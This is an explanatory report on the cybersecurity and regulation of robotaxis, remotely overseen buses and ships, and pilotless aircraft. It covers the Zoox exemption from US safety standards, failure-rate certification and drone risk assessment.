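An attacker who gets into a vehicle's computers may be able to control it without deceiving anyone. In July 2015 the journalist Andy Greenberg drove a Jeep Cherokee on a motorway near St. Louis while two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, interfered with it from a house miles away. He had agreed to the demonstration but did not know what they would do. They turned on the fans, radio and wipers, then cut the power to the wheels, so that pressing the accelerator did nothing. Greenberg could still steer and coasted down an exit ramp. Later, in an empty lot, the researchers disabled the brakes at low speed and the Jeep slid into a ditch.

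Greenberg noticed each attack at once, so in the formula from the first section, his chance of noticing was close to 1, but his chance of having working control over the brakes was zero. A person in the driver's seat can override only the functions that the intruder cannot reach. In the Jeep, the pedal commands passed through systems that the researchers had compromised. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the weakness.

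Some manufacturers have legitimate remote access to such systems. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, isolated from outside networks. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

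Yutong replied that updates require the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The two accounts conflict on whether the connection could affect the power supply, and Ruter's is based on examining a bus isolated from the network. Ruter found that the capability existed but did not find that anyone had used it, and it did not claim that Yutong could steer a bus. A driver whose bus lost power could probably still steer it to the side of the road but could not get it moving again. If all of a city's buses stopped at once, each would need a tow truck.

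A crew can be more useful when an attack cuts communications but does not affect the controls. In August 2026, the US Coast Guard and FBI boarded two ships in the Gulf of Mexico after signs that hackers had broken into their networks, according to The Straits Times' *Two US-bound vessels apparently compromised by hackers, US officials say* (2026). Mehr, an Iranian government-backed news outlet, said one of them, the tanker *VL Prosperity*, lost communications for 30 hours.

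The Coast Guard said it had no reports of disrupted operations or danger to crews (Greig, 2026, *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’*). Both statements could be true, because a crew can run a ship without a connection to shore. An uncrewed ship would have had to follow its lost-link procedure for those 30 hours, using computers that the hackers might have altered.

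### One channel to a whole fleet

A company that runs driverless vehicles needs a remote connection to stop them, because a dangerous software fault may require it to take every one off the road within minutes. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo used its connection to direct its cars to pull over. But an intruder who gained control of such a connection could send false orders to the whole fleet.

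If a company runs 4,000 cars and an intruder has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of breaking into each one, the company loses control of 0.4 cars a year on average. If the intruder instead has the same chance of breaking into a control centre that commands all 4,000, the average is still 0.4 cars a year, but a successful break-in takes every car at once, which is much harder for a city to cope with than one hijacked car.

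The harm an intruder could do depends on which commands the cars accept. If they accept only a command to find a safe place and stop, the intruder could block streets and delay ambulances. If they accept steering commands, the intruder could run people over. Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving and the 2 mph limit on Waymo's tool for moving stranded cars would reduce the damage, but only if the car itself enforces them. An intruder who controlled the operations centre could remove a limit that existed only in the centre's software.

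Ruter chose to put a barrier between the manufacturer and the bus. The Yutong bus has only one connection between its critical functions and the outside world, so Ruter can easily disconnect the bus. Ruter can also hold back updates and inspect them before they reach the bus. The bus can still receive remote updates, which can fix security flaws, but the manufacturer cannot change the bus at will. Ruter warned that newer buses, with more closely connected systems, will be harder to isolate.

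A driverless taxi company cannot disconnect its cars so readily, because it uses the connection to help them when they get stuck. It could still require two people to approve any order to the whole fleet, and design the cars to reject orders that their sensors show to be dangerous. The second measure would not stop an intruder from ordering every car to pull over, because each order would look safe on its own.

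### Remote staff abroad

Waymo's use of remote assistants in the Philippines has raised a related concern. In letters to the companies in February 2026, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) warned that hostile actors might physically take over an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", and that staff abroad may be subject to foreign laws instead of US cybersecurity rules.

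Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, responded at a Senate hearing the next day that the company looks for weaknesses and reduces them, and that nobody can hack into a Waymo car and "drive it remotely", according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026). His response addresses the fear of someone taking control of a car, but not deliberately false advice. In Austin, a remote assistant's mistaken answer had already sent a car past a school bus that was loading children, and a dishonest assistant could give the same answer on purpose.

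Waymo says, though, that agents in the Philippine centre can only answer questions that the cars send them, and that the team that can move a stranded car is in the United States. Someone who seized the centre could give bad answers to many cars, but would not have "driver-like control" of the fleet unless the software gave agents more power than Waymo has described.

An employee in Michigan could also take a bribe, and an intruder could reach a US centre over the internet. The main argument against overseas staff is that US authorities would find it harder to inspect the centre, vet its workers or arrest anyone. These are real disadvantages, but moving the jobs to the US would not make the cars better at rejecting bad advice. Regulators would learn more by testing that directly, giving the cars deliberately false advice on a closed track.

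### Attacks on empty cars

People can also attack a driverless car in the street. On 8 June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, people in downtown Los Angeles set fire to several Waymo cars, and Waymo stopped serving the area. A human driver might have left before the crowd arrived, or talked to people, but could also have been beaten or burned. Because the cars were empty, the damage was mostly to property, although burning batteries give off toxic smoke that endangers people nearby.

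A thief also has no driver to threaten in an empty car. In 2024, Los Angeles police arrested a man on suspicion of trying to steal a Waymo car after he got into the driver's seat and could not make the car move. A remote employee, at a safe distance, told him to get out and then called the police. A taxi driver might have had to hand over the keys.

Obstruction is harder to deal with remotely. A driverless car stops for anyone who stands in front of it, and activists in San Francisco used this sort of caution to immobilise robotaxis in 2023. If the car is empty, the main problem is the blocked lane. In September 2024, though, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo car to harass the woman inside, and she could not drive away. Her remote helpers could talk to her and call the police, but they could not safely order the car to push past the men.

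## The Zoox robotaxi and US vehicle standards

Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Waymo's robotaxis still have both because Waymo adapts them from ordinary cars. Passengers in the Zoox car sit facing each other, and either end of the car can be the front. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA cleared Zoox to charge for rides, although the car does not fully meet eight federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and wipers. None of the eight covers how well a car drives, because regulators expected a person to do the driving and the states to license that person.

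### Certifying your own car

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars, whereas in Europe an authority must approve a car's design before the manufacturer may sell it. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the manufacturer attaches a label declaring that its car meets them. The manufacturer can base this declaration on crash tests, computer simulation or engineering judgement. As Zoox (2022) pointed out in a letter to the agency, the manufacturer does not have to submit any evidence, and NHTSA does not issue approvals. NHTSA can check the car afterwards and open an investigation.

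The main safeguard is that a manufacturer may not issue a certificate that it has reason to know is false or misleading. This safeguard works only if the manufacturer and NHTSA agree on what the standards mean, which is difficult for a car that nobody can drive. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, a list of questions that the company had to answer under oath, quotes the legal definition of a driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system". Nobody in a Zoox fits that definition, yet some standards require controls that the driver can operate and warning lights that the driver can see. Either these requirements do not apply to a car without a driver, or such a car cannot comply with them.

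### Zoox declares that its car complies

Zoox certified its car on 30 June 2022. It argued that federal law defines a safety standard in terms of performance, so NHTSA should not require particular hardware if the car achieves the same purpose without it. This argument had some precedent in 2016, when NHTSA accepted that a vehicle could apply the brake itself under a standard that refers to the brake being "depressed". Zoox also reported that it could check 20 standards using NHTSA's published test procedures as written. It made small changes to the procedures for four more and devised its own way of applying the controls for another three.

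NHTSA had already rejected this reasoning for the brake pedal. In December 2020, it stated that a manufacturer could not certify a car without one, and Zoox filed a public comment disagreeing a month later. So Zoox knew how NHTSA read the rule when it attached the label. It could have asked for an exemption first. Koopman described Zoox's strategy as "get on the road and ask forgiveness later" in *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025), a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

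NHTSA sent its questions in September 2022 and opened an investigation in March 2023. In 2024, three of its staff visited Zoox in Las Vegas with measuring equipment. Their report that December listed apparent violations of eight standards. It did not list the missing steering wheel as a violation, because NHTSA had changed its occupant protection rules in 2022 to allow cars without one.

Most of the findings concerned equipment that only a human driver would use. But the inspectors also found that the windshield was not made of the required type of glass, which could matter to passengers in a crash. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said this raised the question of what else crash tests might reveal. Zoox may have been right that a computer doesn't need a mirror, but its certificate also covered the glass, which is a reason to be wary of letting a manufacturer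 decide for itself which rules matter.

In June 2025 Zoox asked for permission to run its cars as a demonstration. Its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) maintained that the company had certified the cars in good faith and that NHTSA had itself created ambiguity by accepting that some manual controls were unnecessary. NHTSA granted the request on 4 August 2025 and closed the investigation. Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that the cars met all the standards.

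### The eight standards

The demonstration exemption did not allow Zoox to charge fares. The company applied for a commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, and NHTSA (2026) granted one that runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards. The last column of the table follows Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*.

| Standard | Subject | What NHTSA waived |
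|---|---|---|
| 103 | Windshield defrosting and defogging | Defrosters |
| 104 | Windshield wiping and washing | Wipers |
| 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Some lighting rules |
| 111 | Rear visibility | Mirrors and the rear view |
| 135 | Brakes | Manual brake controls |
| 201 | Protection of occupants from hitting the interior | Rules on sun visors |
| 205 | Window glass | Some limits on abrasion and distortion of the windshield |
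| 208 | Protection of occupants in a crash | Placement of airbag warning labels |

Brakes, mirrors and wipers show how much a piece of driver's equipment can do besides its obvious job.

The brake standard requires a foot control. The standard is meant to ensure that a car can stop safely in normal driving and in an emergency. In a Zoox, the computer applies the brakes, and the company claims that its design shortens stopping distances. NHTSA can compare stopping distances whether a person or a computer applies the brakes.

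A brake pedal lets a person stop the car when the automation fails to. Even if a Zoox could stop in half the distance of an ordinary car, it could still hit someone its software had not recognised. Passengers can open the doors with an emergency release and call for help on a touchscreen, but they have no brake pedal, so any override has to be done remotely.

The rear-visibility standard requires an inside mirror "of unit magnification" (showing objects at their natural size), an outside mirror, and a camera image of the area behind the car. The mirrors help a driver change lanes safely, and the camera protects people behind a reversing car, especially small children. Zoox replaces the mirrors and the camera image with cameras, infrared cameras, radar and lidar, whose overlapping views cover the full circle around the car.

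A clear view is most of what a human driver needs, because a person who sees a child behind the car recognises the child. Software can have the child in view and still fail to do so, as happened with the woman trapped under the Cruise car. A standard for mirrors therefore cannot be adapted to automated driving systems just by replacing "mirror" with "sensor", because it would also have to test whether the system recognises what its sensors detect.

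Standard 104 requires that "each vehicle shall have a power-driven windshield wiping system". The purpose is to let a driver see in the rain, though the requirement doesn't mention a driver. Zoox wrote on Twitter in 2022 that its vehicle "isn't a car" and so did not have that problem, though its sensors did have to stay clear of water and dirt. The wiper standard does not cover sensors. In the demonstration exemption, NHTSA banned the cars from operating in heavy rain, thick fog, snow or winds above 25 mph.

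### What the exemption requires

Zoox applied under one of the law's four grounds for an exemption, which covers cases where meeting the standards would prevent a manufacturer from selling a vehicle with an "overall safety level at least equal to" that of a compliant vehicle. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements*, the notice that opened the case to public comment in March 2026, adds that the exemption must serve the public interest and the aims of the safety law.

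Europe's airline study used a similar test to compare one pilot with two, whereas NHTSA compares two vehicles. NHTSA asks whether the Zoox, which has no brake pedal, brakes as well as a car with one. It does not assess how well the Zoox drives compared with a person.

The exemption allows 2,500 cars in each 12-month period, or 5,000 over two years. Zoox may not sell them to the public. NHTSA will also use "Operational Authorizations" to control where and how the cars run, and can expand these authorizations as the software improves. In its March notice, the agency proposed setting such terms in public letters so it could change them without a new exemption.

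Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026). All of its remote operators must be in the United States. That rule would not have prevented Waymo's school-bus error in Austin, because the remote agent involved was in Michigan.

The demonstration exemption shows in more detail what NHTSA can demand of remote staff. NHTSA (2025) set these conditions, among others:

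- A trained remote assistant must be on duty whenever the cars are running, "attentive and prepared to initiate each Vehicle to stop", keep it stopped or make it pull over.
- Remote driving is only for recovering or repositioning a car and for other short tasks.
- Field staff must be available to go to any car and move it.
- Zoox could run no more than 50 cars at once until it had reported on a full month of driving and met NHTSA to discuss it.
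- Zoox must report a crash or injury within one business day, and within five days any case in which a car was stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes.
- Every month, Zoox must list each unplanned piece of help from a remote assistant, each attempt to reach a minimal risk condition and each loss of connection lasting more than 15 seconds.

The first condition goes further than Waymo's usual practice, in which agents wait for a help request from a car. An assistant who must be ready to stop each car needs a way to know when it should stop. If one assistant is responsible for many cars, though, being "attentive" may require little more than being awake and on duty. NHTSA kept part of the letter confidential, including one entire condition, so outsiders can't tell whether the letter limits how many cars each assistant may handle.

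The requirement for field staff compensates for the fact that nobody can get into a Zoox and drive it away. If a car with pedals is blocking a fire engine, a firefighter or police officer may be able to move it. With a Zoox, the company has to send someone with the right equipment or move the car remotely, and both could take a while during a citywide power cut.

Monthly reports on remote help would also include a figure that no company gave the Senate inquiry. TTD, a federation of US transport unions, opposed the commercial exemption and asked NHTSA to require data on remote interventions if it granted the exemption anyway. Union members' jobs are at stake, but the request is reasonable. The demonstration letter requires Zoox to send its reports to NHTSA but doesn't require it to publish them.

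### The missing driving test

In the United States, the manufacturer of a conventional car certifies it, and a state licenses the driver after testing their eyesight, knowledge of traffic law and driving. When an automated driving system replaces the driver, the manufacturer still certifies the car, but no federal authority gives the system a driving test.

In a passage of the exemption notice quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged that there are "no performance requirements" for the system that replaces the driver, and that it has no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. A robotaxi with mirrors and a brake pedal would not need an exemption, however poor its driving software. Zoox needed one because its robotaxi lacks wipers and a brake pedal, among other things.

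State regulators can fill some of the gap. California could suspend Cruise's permits after the dragging, but Arizona had no comparable approval process when Uber was testing there. But state and federal regulators can each leave the problem to the other. California requires self-driving cars to meet federal standards, yet when reporters asked about the inspectors' findings in early 2025, its Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the federal review was still open and referred other questions to NHTSA and Zoox. Nevada, where the cars were also on the road, had taken no action either.

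NHTSA can seek a recall when driving software proves dangerous, as it did with Cruise and with Waymo's school-bus violations. But a recall comes after the failure, whereas a state requires a 16-year-old to pass a driving test before driving alone.

Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said that the Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". He therefore plans to watch the cars closely, adjust the exemption's conditions according to how they behave and withdraw it if major safety problems appear.

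Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, told Axios that there seemed to be "a finger on the scale" in favour of mass deployment, and that "there's no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe. The second claim is too strong if applied to all robotaxis, because the insurers' institute found that Waymo's cars crashed about two-thirds less often than human drivers. Her objection is stronger for Zoox, because Waymo's record comes from different software and cars, and Zoox had only 105 cars in its demonstration fleet when NHTSA approved up to 5,000.

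A rough calculation shows what a fleet of each size could prove. It assumes every car drives 100 miles a day, an invented figure. For human drivers, it uses the institute's rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles and a national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

| | 105 cars | 5,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in a year | 3.8 million | 183 million |
| Crashes expected from human drivers | About 16 | About 740 |
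| Deaths expected from human drivers | 0.05 | 2.2 |

In a year, the small fleet could show whether Zoox's cars have far more or far fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers do. If the cars had five crashes where human drivers would have had 16, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. A year of driving could show almost nothing about deaths. Even with no deaths, the cars would have to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was below that of human drivers. That would take 105 cars about 65 years, or 5,000 cars about 16 months.

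NHTSA therefore could not have waited for proof about deaths, because only a large fleet can supply it. It could have required good evidence about ordinary crashes before agreeing to a limit of 5,000 vehicles. It can still do much the same through the staged authorizations, which restrict the fleet to certain roads and conditions until the data justify more. The stages protect people only if NHTSA is willing to refuse the next one. The abstract of its decision describes authorizations that expand as the technology "matures" but gives no crash rate that would stop the expansion.

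### Rewriting the standards

An exemption is temporary, and NHTSA is also changing the standards themselves. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that supports such exemptions, argued in its comment on the Zoox case that requirements for pedals, mirrors and wipers reflect an assumption that a human would be in control, not an objective definition of safety. This is largely right about the equipment, since requiring a wiper protects nobody when there is no driver to look through the windshield.

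In March 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said he had approved the next round of proposed changes for vehicles without human drivers, Carrier Management (2026) reported. One proposal would drop the gear display requirement for these cars. Another would free them from the rules on wiping and defrosting about six months after NHTSA finalizes it, although manufacturers could still fit the equipment, according to PolicyRisk's *Zoox Begs for Break on Self-Driving Car Safety Rules*. On the day of the exemption, the Associated Press noted in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) that the brake pedal requirement could be dropped next. NHTSA also plans to make exemptions easier to get, with a rule that would let it exempt cars built before the exemption takes effect.

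A standard for how well automated vehicles drive is further away. NHTSA is working with a branch of SAE International to develop the first performance standards for these vehicles over the next three years, to about 2029.

NHTSA could impose conditions on Zoox's remote staff, reports and operating areas only because Zoox needed an exemption. Once the equipment standards no longer require a pedal or mirrors, a manufacturer can certify a car like the Zoox itself, and NHTSA can no longer set such conditions through an exemption. If the equipment rules change in 2027 and the driving standard follows in 2029, companies will be able to build any number of cars without manual controls for about two years, under fewer federal conditions than Zoox faces now. NHTSA would still have crash reports and recalls. It could avoid the gap by keeping the reporting and staffing conditions for every car without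 manual controls until the driving standard is ready, though it might need new legal authority.

Tesla may certify its Cybercab itself rather than seek an exemption. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had not applied for one and was unlikely to. Tesla launched the car the following month. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise and Aurora, said that NHTSA's statement about its limited authority would help Tesla self-certify, because the quality of the driving system is not central to meeting the standards. If Tesla does so while the brake standard still requires a foot control, it will be taking much the same risk that Zoox took in 2022.

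### UN and British rules

The main requirement of the UN regulation on automated driving that governments approved in June 2026 is that a manufacturer show its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and have a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. Track and road tests check the manufacturer's claims, and it must keep reporting on how the cars perform after sale. The UN prepared one version for countries that use type approval and another that countries with self-certification, such as the United States, can choose to adopt.

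Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024, also requires a vehicle to be able to drive itself safely and legally before it can be approved. The government must write safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. If a vehicle carries passengers but nobody on board is responsible for it, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

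Both sets of rules cover how safely a vehicle drives, which US equipment standards do not, but "careful and competent" sets no numerical threshold. Regulators still have to decide how many miles, which tests and what crash rate are enough, and like NHTSA they have too little evidence about rare deaths. The British approach has the advantage of licensing the remote organisation separately, so a regulator can examine the people watching the car as well as the car.

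## Certifying aircraft with no pilot on board

Zoox could certify its own robotaxi, but the maker of a passenger aircraft needs a type certificate from an aviation authority before it can sell the design. Much of the authority's review concerns what can fail, how often, and with what consequences. Designers of crewed aircraft may rely on the pilot to handle some failures, but the designer of a pilotless air taxi must find another way to handle each of them. By December 2026, the FAA had not certified a pilotless air taxi.

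### How often a failure may happen

Failures with worse consequences have to be rarer. Engineers list what each system does, work out what would happen if it failed and assign each failure to one of four severity levels. They then have to show that the failure is rare enough for its level. The table gives the limits in FAA guidance for one class of small aeroplane.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate |
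|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew can barely cope, serious injuries | 1 in 1 million |
| Catastrophic | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 10 million |

For an airliner, the limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause such a failure, however unlikely the fault is.

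Neogi, Graydon and colleagues explain in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the standard method for classifying failures requires analysts to describe how the crew would respond to each one. If the expected response would prevent a crash, analysts assign the failure a milder class, and the designer may use less reliable equipment. The method does not normally quantify the chance that the crew responds badly.

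Boeing assumed that if software on the 737 MAX wrongly pushed the nose down, pilots would recognise the problem and counter it. That assumption failed on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, when a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow gave false readings and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Aviation authorities then asked two SAE committees to address human behaviour in safety assessments. In 2025 Neogi and colleagues found that the industry still had no well-established guide to checking analysts' assumptions about crews.

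### A lost airspeed reading

Suppose ice blocks the airspeed sensor of a small aeroplane. The reading matters because a wing stalls if air flows over it too slowly. A pilot may notice that the reading makes no sense because the engine sounds normal and the nose is at its usual angle. They can then set an engine power and nose angle known to give a safe speed, and land. Analysts might class the failure as Minor in clear weather and accept it once in 1,000 hours.

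With no pilot, an autopilot that relies on this sensor may slow the aircraft until it stalls if the sensor fails. The failure is therefore classed as Catastrophic and must happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours, a limit 10,000 times stricter than for the same sensor on an aircraft with a pilot.

Adding a second airspeed sensor may not be enough, because a single cause can disable both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sensor fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, well within the limit. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice, they will fail together about once in a million hours, which is ten times too often. A third identical sensor would ice up too. The designer needs to program the aircraft to estimate airspeed in a different way, perhaps from engine power,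 nose angle and satellite navigation, as a pilot would.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, describe an airliner whose four generator control units sat close together beneath a galley sink, which overflowed and ruined all four.

### Keeping the purpose of the crewed rules

One way to certify uncrewed aircraft is to keep the existing rules and satisfy their purpose by other means. *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements* (2025), a white paper from the standards organisation ASTM, argues for applying the FAA's small-aeroplane rules in this way. Each rule addresses a hazard that remains when the pilot moves to the ground. Under this approach, compliance depends on achieving the outcome the rule is meant to secure, its "safety intent", wherever the task is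 done.

The crew of an ordinary aeroplane must be able to put out a fire from their seats. An uncrewed aircraft can meet the purpose of that rule with automatic detection and suppression. A rule about restarting a stopped engine becomes a requirement that the aircraft can accept a restart command, whoever sends it. The rule on birds breaking through the windscreen may not apply to an aircraft without one. Where a remote pilot needs information to do a job, the requirement to provide it can move to the control station. Faults in the control station can bring down an aircraft, as they did at Nogales.

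Zoox made a similar argument about its missing brake pedal. Unlike Zoox, an aircraft maker must persuade the authority to accept each substitute before it receives a certificate.

ASTM also rejects a proposal to make every failure limit ten times stricter for uncrewed aircraft. It argues that the existing method already tightens the limits where a pilot would have helped, as with the airspeed sensor, and that there is no reason to tighten them for failures a pilot could never have fixed. This argument is convincing only for failures that engineers have listed. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction. So in roughly a quarter of the incidents, the crew had to work out for themselves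 how to respond.

The white paper concedes part of this point, saying its contributors know of no industry guidelines for showing that a list of automated functions covers every situation an aircraft might encounter. Several contributors work for companies, including Wisk and Reliable Robotics, that would benefit from using the existing rules, though NASA also contributed.

US operating rules require pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them. This is meant to prevent collisions, which radar, cameras and radio position reports can also help do. They may even do it better than a pilot, who can easily miss an aircraft on a collision course because it hardly moves across the windscreen. But the rules don't specify how far away a pilot must spot another aircraft or how many they may miss, and designers need those figures to build a system that replaces the pilot's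 eyes.

RTCA, a US standards body, defines "well clear" for larger drones using a horizontal distance of 4,000 feet, a height difference of 450 feet and a time margin of 35 seconds. But in September 2025 the FAA still listed requirements for automated see-and-avoid among its unsolved challenges. The white paper excludes operating rules such as see-and-avoid, leaving regulators to address them when they approve the operation. Safety intent therefore defines what the system must achieve but not how reliably it must do so, which is the harder question for see-and-avoid.

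### Setting requirements by the risk of the flight

The other approach starts with where the aircraft will fly and what it could hit. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities from many countries, developed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which European regulators use for medium-risk drones. The operator scores the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the combined result determines how much evidence of safety the regulator will want.

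Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. Its drone is 2 metres across, has a top speed of 30 metres per second and flies below 500 feet in airspace without air traffic control. The table uses version 2.5 of the method.

| Step | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting ground risk | Size, speed and population density | 6 |
| Credit for shelter | Most people are indoors | −1 |
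| Credit for a parachute | A slower impact does less harm | −1 |
| Final ground risk | | 4 |
| Air risk | Low flight over a built-up area | c, on a scale from a to d |
| Assurance level | Ground risk 4 combined with air risk c | IV, on a scale from I to VI |

Each point of ground risk represents a roughly tenfold change in danger. At a score of 4, about one loss of control in 1,000 would kill someone on the ground. At assurance level III, the drone should go out of control no more than about once in 1,000 hours, which limits deaths to about one per million hours. This flight needs the stricter level IV, which allows about one loss of control in 10,000 hours, because the drone might meet other aircraft. The operator could qualify for level III by showing that crewed aircraft rarely use that airspace, which would lower the air risk to b.

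Over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, the same drone would start at a ground risk of 4 instead of 6. With the parachute credit and an air risk of b, it would need only level II. The rules for crewed aircraft are not relaxed for flights over empty fields, because they mainly protect the people on board.

SORA lets operators use modest equipment where a crash would probably hurt nobody, but its result depends on the data they enter. A population map may miss a weekend market, and the credit given for a parachute assumes that it will open. The method also excludes aircraft that carry people, so an air taxi company cannot use it to avoid full certification.

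### The FAA's rule for drones beyond visual range

In the United States, companies generally need individual permission to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. A proposed set of rules called Part 108 would make such flights routine. It covers drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, and flying up to 400 feet above the ground (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). As in SORA, requirements would be stricter over more densely populated areas. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the FAA has accepted, a process closer to how car makers certify their vehicles than to type certification.

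Under ordinary US rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the aircraft and has the final say over it. The proposed Part 108 would instead put the main responsibility on the company. The company would appoint an operations supervisor, who answers for the safety of all its flights, and flight coordinators, who oversee individual flights and can intervene. Neither would need a pilot's licence. That makes sense if the drone flies itself and a coordinator only sends simple commands, because most safety decisions are then made in the drone's design and the company's procedures.

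The most disputed part is the see-and-avoid provision, under which crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter would have to avoid a drone that may be too small to see in time. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants the FAA to require drones to detect all aircraft, including those that do not broadcast. This would make drones heavier and more expensive, but it would put the duty to avoid collisions on the operators who choose to fly without a pilot on board.

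The FAA reopened public comments on this issue in January 2026 and sent the final rule for White House review in July. It missed Congress's 7 December deadline, and the rule was still under review the next day (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

### Wisk's pilotless air taxi

Wisk is asking the FAA to certify the Generation 6, an electric air taxi with four passenger seats and no pilot. It takes off vertically and cruises on a wing. A supervisor on the ground would oversee each flight and could intervene, for instance by sending the aircraft to another landing site, but would not routinely fly it by hand.

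Wisk wants each supervisor to oversee several aircraft. In July 2026 it announced that one person had managed three in a simulation with NASA, alongside ordinary air traffic (Daleo, 2026, *NASA, Boeing’s Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough*). The result supports the business case more than the safety case. A supervisor who is busy with one aircraft cannot be counted on to rescue another within seconds, so the failure analysis can assume little help from that person. The FAA framework requires automation that is solely responsible for a task to "reliably identify and execute appropriate behaviors for all possible operational conditions".

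A pilot on board would not help with every failure. McCormick and colleagues point out that a person cannot directly control the speed of each rotor during vertical flight on designs with separate lifting rotors. If the aircraft loses all power while hovering, no pilot can glide it to the ground. Makers of piloted air taxis must therefore also rely on software and several batteries to handle these failures. A pilot helps more when the aircraft can still fly but the plan has to change, for example because a crowd has gathered on the landing site.

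An FAA-sponsored simulator study gives some support to companies that want to automate the response to failures. In *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle*, Martos and Duerksen (2026) had three licensed pilots fly a remotely piloted aircraft with the kind of automation found in new aeroplanes. Three people who had never flown used a simpler system that handled equipment failures by itself. The non-pilots flew more safely and precisely. With such small groups, this is thin evidence, and the researchers had chosen the failures, including faulty battery cooling, in advance. The study shows that good automation can handle problems its designers foresaw better than a trained person can.

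Wisk's Generation 6 had made its first flight by January 2026, with a vertical take-off, a hover and some stabilised manoeuvres, according to Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026). In October Wisk opened a landing pad at Hollister, California, where it plans to test landings without GPS. A helicopter with a pilot on board will use the pad first. Later tests will begin with the Generation 6 hovering and are scheduled to run into early 2028, according to AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026). Archer, another air taxi company, expected to complete its purchase of Wisk from Boeing by the end of 2026.

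AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reported that no electric air taxi, piloted or not, had yet received an FAA type certificate. Some companies are automating existing aeroplanes instead. Joby sent a self-flying Cessna Caravan across the country with an operator monitoring from the ground and a safety pilot on board. Joby said the safety pilot did not touch the controls on the eastbound crossing. Reliable Robotics also kept a safety pilot on board its Caravan in New Mexico while a remote pilot oversaw it from California.

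### China's certificate for the EH216-S

In October 2023, China's civil aviation authority gave a type certificate to a pilotless passenger aircraft, the EH216-S, made by the Chinese company EHang. The aircraft has two seats, 16 propellers and no controls for the passengers. It follows a preset route while staff monitor it from a ground station. The authority wrote special conditions for this design instead of reinterpreting its rules for crewed aircraft line by line or relying on a general risk score.

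In March 2025 the authority also issued operating certificates to an EHang subsidiary in Guangzhou and a partner company in Hefei, allowing them to carry paying passengers, starting with sightseeing. Sightseeing flights are easier to make safe than a taxi service because the operator can pick a short route, keep the ground below it fairly clear and cancel flights in bad weather. Wisk is aiming for trips across cities, where it would have less control over all three.

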